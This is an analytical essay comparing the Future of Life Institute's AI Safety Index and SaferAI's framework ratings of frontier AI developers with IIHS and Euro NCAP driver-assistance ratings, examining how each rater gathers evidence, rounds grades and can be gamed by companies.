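# Disclosure-based scorecards of frontier AI developers compared with test-based vehicle safety ratings

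## Two ways to grade safety from outside

A safety rating is a public grade that an outside party gives to a product or its maker. Car buyers have had such ratings for decades. More recently, a few nonprofits have begun to publish similar ratings for frontier AI developers, the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

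Test-based ratings and disclosure-based scorecards both give marks, a ranking and advice for the lowest scorer, but raters produce them in very different ways. A car rater produces a test-based rating by running trials on a car under a protocol, a published procedure that fixes how to run and score each test. An AI rater produces a disclosure-based scorecard mostly by reading a company's public documents, and perhaps press reports and the company's answers to a questionnaire, then grading the company's safety practices. One of the AI scorecards also uses results from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions that other researchers put to the models), but most of its evidence still comes from what the company wrote.

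### The four raters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, now mainly AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card that began in November 2024 and now comes out twice a year. This edition grades nine companies and is written for both specialists and the general public. FLI's staff gather the evidence, and seven outside experts, most of them academics, assign the grades. FLI is funded by donors. According to its *Finances* page, the largest by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made an unconditional gift in 2021, and FLI accepts no money from governments, big technology companies or anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence. However, Elon Musk funded FLI's first grant programme soon after it was founded in 2014, and the index now grades his company xAI. FLI also campaigns for its own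 policy positions on AI.

SaferAI is younger, founded in 2023. The OECD's profile of its managing director, *Henry Papadatos*, lists it as a France-based nonprofit for AI risk management. It too grades companies. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had made public. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed only one policy document from each of twelve companies. They write for regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build on the models. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI complained that other industries had spent decades refining risk management and that the AI companies' policies made no explicit reference to that work. SaferAI's funding is harder to trace. According to a grant page on Manifund, a website for funding projects, it has several institutional and private backers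 from the AI safety field but can't name them all in public. This is a little awkward because SaferAI grades companies on transparency, and it leaves readers unable to check for conflicts of interest.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit funded by car insurers. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959, and it began its own research a decade later, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. More than 100 insurers now split its budget in proportion to the premiums they collect, according to IIHS's *Membership* page. Insurers lose money when people crash, so their interests mostly match those of drivers. IIHS grades products, specifically car models, for car buyers, knowing that car makers will also watch the results. Its crash ratings go back to 1995. The ratings relevant here, which cover the safeguards in partial automation, began in March 2024 with IIHS's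 *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

Euro NCAP does a similar job in Europe, and has used dummies in crash tests since 1997. A consortium of European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies supports it, and it describes itself as neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. Around 90 per cent of new cars sold carry a valid star rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* page. Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately from the stars, and published the first of these grades, for ten cars, in October 2020 (Euro NCAP, 2020).

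Euro NCAP's funding raises more concern about independence than IIHS's does. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires the sponsor who nominates a model to pay for the test, and the sponsor is often the car's own maker. To limit the sponsor's influence, Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the test car, which must be an ordinary production car picked at random. The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory, but no brand may use the same one more than three times in a row.

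### Partial automation and the driver who stops watching

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver must keep watching the road. Engineers call it Level 2, and Euro NCAP calls it assisted driving. It combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows behind a slower vehicle, and lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are well-known examples.

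None of these cars drives itself, even if its brand name suggests otherwise. The driver still has to handle many routine tasks, check that the automation is working properly, and take over when it isn't. The hazard is that people are bad at monitoring a system that rarely fails. On an ordinary stretch of motorway the driver has almost nothing to do, so their attention drifts or they pick up a phone. If the car then meets a situation its designers did not provide for, nobody is driving for some seconds. IIHS allows at most ten seconds between the moment a driver disengages and the first proper alert, and a car at 110 km/h covers about 300 metres in that time.

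Thatcham Research, a British partner of Euro NCAP, wrote in *World's first Assisted Driving Grading unveiled* that confusion about the limits of assisted driving systems had already led to serious collisions and deaths. The systems' safety benefit is doubtful. IIHS president David Harkey said when the ratings came out that there was "little evidence it makes driving safer", even if some drivers find long trips easier.

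The raters closely examine safeguards, the features meant to prevent misuse or inattention. A camera may track the driver's eyes, a chime may sound when the driver looks away from the road, and after enough ignored warnings the car may slow down and keep the automation off for the rest of the trip. IIHS grades only such safeguards and some design choices that could encourage a driver to stop paying attention. Euro NCAP also grades how well the system assists, on the principle, set out in its *Assisted Driving Gradings Explained*, that strong assistance doesn't help without equally strong driver engagement.

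### What an AI developer lets outsiders see

An AI rater has two main documents to work from. The first is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Stelling and colleagues recommend a framework built around if-then rules. If a model's measured abilities pass a threshold, protections of a stated strength must be in place, and if the company can't achieve them, it stops development or release until it can. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the model-evaluation nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development, timetables for testing and plans for oversight among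 the usual contents.

The other document is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, testing and safeguards. It covers one model at one moment, while a framework describes what the company will do. The developer decides which tests to describe in the system card and in how much detail.

Regulators have begun to rely on the frameworks. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give one to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation.

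Beyond this, outsiders see little. Anyone can use a released model and try to make it misbehave, and some developers give chosen testers access before release. The public can't see models still in internal use, tests left out of system cards, or how well a company protects its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. FLI gave up on grading this protection because companies so seldom disclose anything about it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier labs were disclosing less and that independent testing did not always confirm what developers reported.

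FLI says that it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A car rater under the same constraint would have to grade brakes from the manufacturer's description instead of testing them.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades only what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company a point for naming its web crawler but none for its main public datasets, which it keeps secret. Under the rules, a developer can earn the point on labour practices by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. This scoring is reasonable for an index of openness. FLI and SaferAI attempt the harder task of inferring from the documents how safely a company behaves, or at least how safely it has committed to behave.

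### Five things a rater might establish

These methods are easier to compare when "Is it safe?" is split into five narrower questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. A promise exists. The company has written down that it will do something.
2. The company keeps the promise.
3. The product behaves as claimed under test.
4. The product behaves that way in use, with ordinary people and no examiner present.
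5. Fewer people come to harm.

Careful reading can settle level one, but usually nothing more. xAI provides a real example of the gap between levels one and two. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then, as Stelling and colleagues point out, released Grok 4 without a model card. Outsiders could see this breach because the missing item was itself a publication. If xAI had promised to run a test internally and skipped it, a reader of its documents could not have known.

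Level three requires someone to test the product itself. IIHS engineers block the lens of the driver-monitoring camera, look down, or hold a phone-sized foam block, and record how the car responds and how quickly. They judge its attention alerts by these results rather than by the maker's claims.

However, the test result applies only to that car on that day. Level four concerns how the same alert works in everyday use, such as at dusk, with a driver in sunglasses who has owned the car for two years and learned which warnings to ignore. Raters can get closer to these conditions, though still with professionals on planned drives. IIHS runs some of its trials on public roads, with a second employee in the passenger seat, and Euro NCAP (2025) announced that from 2026 it would check the accuracy of speed-limit information during on-road driving.

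Level five requires records of what happened to people, which car safety has. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister body of IIHS, collects claims data from companies covering over 85 per cent of the American private car insurance market. Its analysts found overall collision losses 15 to 17 per cent lower for vehicles with electronic stability control, a system that helps a driver keep control in a skid. Such figures measure harm itself, which no test track can do, but they arrive only after the cars have been on the road for some time. They can also mislead, because careful drivers may be more likely to buy the safer car.

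For AI, there is little evidence from real-world outcomes. The disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent have not happened, so there is no database of insurance claims to consult. Older industries learned much of their safety practice from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues observe, but AI developers have to prepare for abilities their models don't have yet. More ordinary harms do occur, and FLI tracks major reported incidents, but it admits that many such harms are hard to count or to attribute to a particular company.

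Doing well at one of the five levels does not always require doing well at the levels below it. A car whose maker promised nothing can have an excellent record on the road. A developer can keep every promise in a framework that sets its danger threshold so high that no model would reach it before release. SaferAI's method would miss this because it checks whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues acknowledge.

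Reading a company's disclosures is still more than a substitute for testing, because a test result applies only to the thing tested. IIHS warns that its ratings apply only to specific models, even where the maker sells a system under the same name in other cars. With AI, much of the worry is about models that nobody has built yet, which can't be tested. But a rater can already examine what the company has bound itself to do, who inside it can say no, and whether it has gone back on its word before. If outsiders want any warning about the next model, some of that warning will have to come from examining the company.

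### Gaming

A company games a rating when it raises its grade without a matching improvement in the safety the grade is meant to measure. For example, a restaurant owner who knows that the hygiene inspector comes on the first Tuesday of each month might scrub the kitchen only the night before. The inspector would accurately report a clean kitchen, but customers would eat food from a dirty one for most of the month. If the inspector graded written hygiene policies instead, the owner could get a good grade by hiring a good writer, without scrubbing the kitchen at all.

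Neither version requires lying. Stelling and colleagues concede that public scoring, presumably including their own, may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputations.

Plenty of effort to improve a rating is still honest. IIHS says that manufacturers design cars with its tests in mind, and that it wants them to. If a manufacturer stiffens a car's frame to pass a crash test, and the frame then holds in real crashes, the rating has worked as intended. But the grade goes up whether or not the frame holds in real crashes, so people outside the company can't tell from the grade which has happened.

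## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 edition of the index came out in July. FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators, and the seven outside experts used it to give each of the nine companies a letter grade. A choice at any of these steps can change a company's grade.

### From evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) picked the companies mainly from the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, a French company, had no grade in the previous edition. DeepSeek no longer had a model in the top ten when FLI made its selection, but FLI kept it for one more round because DeepSeek was still investing heavily.

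The indicators fall into six domains. Risk assessment (six indicators) covers a company's tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders took part. Current harms (nine) covers benchmark scores, privacy, watermarking, reported incidents and military work. Safety frameworks (four) uses categories and some evidence from SaferAI, so agreement between the two scorecards here is weaker confirmation than it looks. Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and accountability (four) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. Information sharing (ten) covers published specifications, voluntary pledges, incident reports and lobbying.

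For each indicator, FLI's staff fill a grading sheet with facts about the nine companies. On bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws, the sheet records that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new method that defeats its safeguards across the board, that xAI's programme excludes the model's behaviour altogether, and that staff found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Few indicators receive their own score. Reviewers instead consider each domain as a whole and use a short scale to give each company one letter grade for it.

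The grading scale sets absolute standards and doesn't rank companies against each other. In risk assessment, a C means partial assessments with little outside input and serious harms mostly under control. An A requires excellent evaluations and "no serious harm potential". This combination is odd because a company could test its model very well, find that it is dangerous, and lose the A as a result.

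FLI does not set weights within a domain, so one reviewer can treat benchmark results as decisive while another ignores them. Not every reviewer grades every domain. FLI converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale (A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F) and averages them to get a domain score. The overall score is the equally weighted average of the six domain scores. Individual reviewers' grades stay confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a B- reflects agreement among seven reviewers or a split between an A and a D.

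Because reviewers decide how to weight the indicators, they could apply the new one on military work unevenly. FLI's sheets describe defence contracts or partnerships at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. But according to FLI, the reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic, which had also refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic still got the best grade in that domain, so the effect was probably small, but fixed weights would have made the reviewers apply the indicator to every company.

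The index's last source is a survey that FLI emailed to the companies on 20 April. FLI counts 35 questions, though the printed form has 34, and almost half concern whistleblowing. The rest cover outside testing before release, models in internal use, safety teams and emergency plans. Most are multiple choice, companies may skip any question, and FLI publishes the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not replied.

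### The results

The table gives the Future of Life Institute's grades, with each company's overall grade from the previous edition, Winter 2025, for comparison.

| Company | Overall | Score | Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
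| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | none | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

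Three companies lead, Meta is in the middle, and the other five are behind it. The three leaders all get their best grades in information sharing, as expected of a scorecard based largely on disclosure. Their lead doesn't depend on that domain. Without it, their published letter grades average about 2.4, 2.0 and 1.8, which keeps them in the same order and well ahead of the other six.

The best grade for existential safety is a D+, and six of the nine companies fail. (FLI's list of key findings gives the best grade as a C-, which contradicts the table.) The reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They ranked those companies ahead of the others only because the three had done more of the relevant research and given more support to outside researchers.

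### How much a letter means

FLI gives Anthropic an overall score of 2.66, but the company's six published letter grades average 2.55 (C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+ are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3). The difference comes from rounding. Each letter seems to mark the highest grade boundary the score has reached, so a C+ covers everything from 2.3 up to 2.7, and these six letters could come from an average anywhere between 2.55 and 2.90. The overall letters follow the same rule. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because it falls short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

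Rounding down is a normal convention, but much of the news coverage depended on it. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter grade, which is also reasonable, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI would still have a C+, xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, would then be false, as would the report of three failing grades in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

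Rounding scores to letter grades can change how companies rank. Averaging the domain letter grades puts Alibaba Cloud (0.68) ahead of Z.ai (0.57), but FLI's unrounded figures put Z.ai ahead, 0.88 to 0.87. I would not read anything into either ordering, and regulators should not either.

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C has the same problem. Its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary at 2.3, though FLI still calls 2.28 a C+ in one passage of its results. Because the score is an average of six domains, a drop of 0.03 means a total drop of 0.18 points across them. One step on the letter scale is usually 0.3 points. If three to seven reviewers graded each domain, they gave 18 to 42 letter grades in all, and lowering two to four of those by one step would account for OpenAI's whole decline.

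Several changes could explain the drop of a few steps. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined the panel, and a new reviewer may mark harder. FLI also added two indicators to current harms, one on military work and one on major incidents. OpenAI's long entry under incidents includes lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for a suicide and a fatal overdose, and reports that staff had flagged a user's conversations months before that user carried out a mass shooting. OpenAI had also released a newer model. The drop might therefore reflect worse conduct, a wider definition of harm or a stricter panel, and readers can't separate these explanations using the published figures. FLI could rule out the last by publishing an average for the returning reviewers only.

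Larger changes are harder to dismiss. A D requires at least 1.0, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points since the winter, and DeepSeek at least 0.53. An obvious possible cause of xAI's drop is the large number of sexualised images that its Grok chatbot produced in January. FLI's key findings mention xAI's drop but not DeepSeek's, even though half a point is a lot on this scale.

FLI says that it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company over time, but comparisons across the four editions have become looser than that suggests. The first edition covered six companies and had seven reviewers. The Summer 2025 edition had six reviewers (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Winter 2025 edition had 35 indicators, according to The American Bazaar, and FLI's Sabina Nong saw two clusters of companies in it, with the same three companies leading. That broad pattern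 has held despite the changes in panel and method, which makes it more believable than a change of a few hundredths in a company's score.

### Checking what companies say

The index's main weakness, which FLI acknowledges, is that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. For DeepSeek's V4 model, the entry on biological and chemical risk reads "Not Mentioned". DeepSeek may not have tested whether the model would help with weapons, or it may have tested this and not published the results. It gets an F for risk assessment either way. Car raters don't face this ambiguity, because a track test reveals a missing attention alert whatever the carmaker has published.

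Readers can verify whether a document exists. Five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Occasionally an outsider can check whether a disclosure is complete. Anthropic publishes its Claude chatbot's system prompts, the standing instructions that steer its behaviour, but the programmer Simon Willison reported that the public version leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. FLI's sheet includes his finding.

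Reviewers have a much harder time establishing whether a company keeps its promises. One survey question covers how far the company has put its safety framework into practice. Google DeepMind ticked "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta "substantially implemented", and OpenAI "implementation in progress". The option Anthropic and Meta chose came with a request to list what was still missing, but their printed answers list nothing. The survey gives reviewers no way to tell whether OpenAI is furthest behind or just has the strictest idea of what "implemented" means.

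FLI has better evidence on whistleblowing because former employees talk to journalists and go to court. Meta's policy scores 8 out of 10 for its provisions on AI safety. But Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The reviewers marked Meta down for this mismatch between policy and practice, which a scorecard based only on Meta's documents would not have reflected.

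Incident records similarly provide information that the companies did not volunteer. The sheets cite a New Mexico jury that found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, with penalties of $375 million. They also cite researchers' estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children, and a security firm's discovery that DeepSeek had left a database of over a million records open to anyone. However, the sheets mix court findings with untested allegations, and FLI warns reviewers that some of the military items rest on contested reporting. The sheets also don't adjust for usage. A chatbot with more users will probably generate more incidents, and FLI has no equivalent of an insurer's claims per insured car.

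The benchmarks are the part of the index most like a test-based rating. FLI uses four sets of results from outside researchers, so the scores don't depend on companies' own claims. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that includes attempts to extract harmful answers, Alibaba's model scored 0.98 out of 1, OpenAI's 0.97, Anthropic's 0.96 and Mistral's 0.67. The scores didn't determine the grades, since Alibaba got only a C- for current harms. Reviewers described passing such tests as "basic functionality", and FLI treats the scores as a minimum standard. There are also doubts about what benchmarks measure.

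The benchmark evidence also has gaps. Meta's Muse Spark has no result on any of the four benchmarks, so its D- rests entirely on other evidence. Google's model scored zero on one part of HELM Safety, a test of social bias that requires an exact match to the expected answer. That looks more like a formatting failure than a sign that every answer was biased, and Google's printed average of 0.87 is correct only if the zero is excluded. The sheets also don't always cover the same model from a company. They use Grok 4.1 for xAI's risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for protection against tampering and Grok 4.3 for the benchmarks. FLI's letter grade for a company necessarily combines several AI models, whereas an IIHS rating covers a single car model.

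With this much material, the index contains some mistakes. FLI credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but FLI's own grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security flaws. The incident sheet lists a survey answer about emergency planning under Alibaba Cloud, which did not submit a survey response. The wording matches Z.ai's answer, so someone apparently put it in the wrong row. When asked whether it had released the same model that it tested, Google DeepMind ticked the box for changes fully described in its documentation. But it added that it had not mentioned the changes in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and pointed to a fuller report on an earlier model. The grading sheet reproduces the ticked box without this qualification.

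### Routes to a better grade

On its website, the Future of Life Institute describes its advice to each company as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort", but some of the advice is quite demanding. OpenAI's leaders would have to give up their power to override an internal safety group, and the company would have to assess the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, however, could follow two of their three recommendations, to publish a safety framework and to publicise a whistleblowing policy, mostly by writing documents. A good law firm could probably draft both in a few weeks without any work on the companies' models.

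Written commitments alone would not earn a company a high grade. The four companies without a framework got some credit for signing general safety pledges, but none scored above a D- in that domain. One reviewer dismissed the pledges as generic. Reviewers also complained that published frameworks lacked measurable thresholds and that the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. An experienced reader can recognize an empty document but can't tell from reading a detailed, sensible one whether the company ignores it.

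Answering FLI's survey is an easier way to raise a score. Completing it counts as one of the ten information-sharing indicators, and the answers supply favourable material for other domains. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, moving one from F to A would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. xAI finished 0.05 short of a D-, so with equal weighting, its failure to return the survey could explain its F, though not the rest of its fall. FLI has a reasonable motive for the indicator, since a company that answers questions is more open than one that doesn't, but the indicator still rewards companies for cooperating with FLI itself.

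A more awkward indicator among the ten gives companies credit for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter that FLI itself organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. FLI argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That is true, but a company could have excellent safeguards and oppose a ban, or sign the letter and change nothing. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only head of a graded company who has signed. Z.ai finished fifth, 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so the credit for his signature may have decided which of the two ranked higher.

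Companies can also benefit from not answering. The survey asked whether outside safety tests had finished before a model went into broad use inside the company. OpenAI answered that they had finished afterwards. The reviewers criticised the delay, and FLI based a recommendation on that criticism. A company with the same practice could have skipped the question and left the reviewers no answer to quote. They might have marked it down for not answering, but because the index has no fixed weights, the company couldn't have known in advance whether silence or disclosure would lower its grade more.

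### Pressure on companies, and their replies

FLI argues that the index turns scattered claims into something a non-specialist can compare, and is repeated often enough for companies to care. The grades do attract attention. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, wrote that the previous edition was not a report card tech companies would want to display. Absolute standards help because no company can look good merely by doing better than xAI, and every company could in principle get an A.

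There is less evidence that the attention changes behaviour. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework in April 2026, but deadlines under European and American law were approaching, and reviewers linked its new attitude to a change of leadership. Over the same period Anthropic, which already had the best grade, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Perhaps it would have weakened its commitments further without the index, but nobody can show that from the grades.

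A stronger argument for the index is that FLI publishes its evidence. Its grading sheets run to dozens of pages, with links, and anyone can check them against the sources or against each other. Readers can see the misplaced survey answer and the missing zero only because FLI published this material. In the survey, companies also disclosed facts they had not published elsewhere, such as the timing of OpenAI's outside tests and details of Google's whistleblowing policy, which are useful even to readers who disagree with every grade.

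FLI is not neutral. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said at the launch that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported. The panel sets the grades, but FLI chooses the panel, the indicators and the evidence. FLI says it picked reviewers with no conflicts of interest, and there is no sign of a financial one, but some reviewers have strong public positions. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". A severe panel would tend to lower every company's grade, so the reviewers' positions are more a reason to doubt the level of the grades than the ranking.

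The graded companies have said little in public that engages with the method. When the Winter 2025 edition came out, xAI answered a request for comment with what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to a news story carried by LexisNexis. More substantial objections appear in the survey answers. One question asked which forms of retaliation against whistleblowers a company's policy explicitly bans. OpenAI objected to the wording, because its policy bans retaliation in general and the law already counts dismissal and demotion as retaliation. The objection is fair, since a policy can lose marks for leaving out a list that would add no legal protection.

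OpenAI and Google DeepMind also defended the independence of their outside testers. OpenAI gives testers free credit to use its models and says this is not a financial incentive because they spend it mainly on the tests. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says that payment never depends on their conclusions. In its account of the grading, FLI still treats such compensation as a limit on the testers' independence. Euro NCAP also accepts money from car makers, but it has rules to limit their influence over the test. FLI has added survey questions about testers' financial ties and relies on the companies to answer them.

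## SaferAI's ratings of risk management

SaferAI's raters grade the commitments in each company's safety framework, without reading other documents or surveying the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies this way in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Five also appear in FLI's index. The other seven are Amazon, Microsoft, the chip maker NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

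### From a policy to a percentage

SaferAI scores each framework on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. For each score, it publishes the passage the score is based on, the reasoning, and advice on how to improve. The frameworks total a little over 100 pages, and the comments total more than 100,000 words.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show when it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers protections, from guarding the model weights to blocking harmful requests, and how the company checks that they still work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who can object. SaferAI took the criteria from an earlier proposal by its founder,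 Siméon Campos, and others, which adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. SaferAI calls the criteria an aspirational benchmark, so low scores were unsurprising.

The scale has seven steps:

- 0: no mention
- 10: a bare acknowledgement
- 25: some information, but sparse
- 50: a structured approach with important gaps
- 75: substantial detail
- 90: comprehensive detail
- 100: the highest possible standard

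SaferAI scores "we will" higher than "we may consider" because outsiders can't hold a company to something it only said it might do. On some criteria, a promise of outside audits can make up for vague wording, since an auditor could check what the company does.

One researcher gave the initial scores in three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. SaferAI admits that the scoring still involves judgement, and the line between 25 and 50 isn't sharp. But SaferAI fixes and publishes its weights, which FLI's reviewers don't, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Meta's three scores for risk indicators are 50, 0 and 25, which give 25 under the stated weights, but the table mistakenly gives 33. Correcting this would lower Meta's overall score by about 0.4 of a point. Several other companies' figures in the same row don't match the stated weights either.

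### One criterion, from 10 to 75

A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept. One criterion requires the company to state its tolerance for every type of danger it tracks, and a description in words is enough.

Amazon's capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which extra protections apply, are the closest its framework comes to a limit on acceptable risk. For weapons of mass destruction, the threshold is a model that gives a non-expert enough help, beyond what an internet search would offer, to reliably produce and deploy one. Amazon implies that such a model would be too dangerous without safeguards, but never states how much harm it would accept or how likely that harm could be. SaferAI gave this approach a score of 25 and advises Amazon to set a maximum for each danger, ideally as a probability and a loss in lives or money.

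Google DeepMind got 10 because it refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining those terms. xAI got 50 because it set numerical thresholds for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage) but no tolerance for losing control of a model. Meta got the highest score, 75, for naming the disasters it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. No company got 0.

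SaferAI also checks whether companies set a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability, and all twelve scored 0 on this criterion. Its glossary gives the example of a less than 1 per cent chance of more than $500 million in damage in a year. A company could easily write down such a number, but showing that a model stays below it would be much harder, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the methods may not exist yet. They score the demonstration separately from the number, so a company could earn marks for stating a tolerance without showing that its model meets it.

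### The twelve scores

The last column below is the average of the first three dimensions, to show what happens without governance. All figures are percentages.

| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 24 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
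| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 16 |
| Amazon | 18 | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| Magic | 11 | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 7 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |

Anthropic's 34 is the plain average of 26, 21, 41 and 49. It ranks first only because of governance, and without that dimension OpenAI would lead by about three points. Anthropic earned its governance marks partly for its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves training and release decisions, and for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives the company's safety reports. G42's rank depends even more on governance, and would fall from third to fifth without it.

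The median score is 18. SaferAI compares it with a "peer ceiling" of 54, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best wording any of the twelve companies has used on each criterion. This comparison is a good answer to companies that call stronger promises impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of them. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75 and the median is 20. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39, and SaferAI suspects that nobody has yet invented the practices it is looking for.

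The ceiling probably overstates what the leading developers would agree to. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. SaferAI itself raises the possibility that a company with weaker models can make ambitious promises with little risk of having to act on them, because its models may never reach its own danger thresholds.

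SaferAI does not score companies that have published no framework. Mistral and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one, but neither had done so when SaferAI made its assessment, so neither appears in the table. Cohere, which did publish a framework, is at the bottom of the table.

The scores also go out of date quickly. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI last updated its ranking in July 2026. The scores in the table are older, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the frameworks behind them. FLI's grading sheets list frameworks dated April 2026 for these three companies, while OpenAI's and xAI's still date from 2025. Meta's new framework, for example, has a section on the loss of control over a model, which its old one did not mention.

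### Reading less

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, considered system cards and research papers as well as frameworks. By July 2025 it rated only frameworks and already used the 65 criteria and the percentage scale, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. Because the two ratings used different evidence, the lower scores can't show that either company's risk management got worse.

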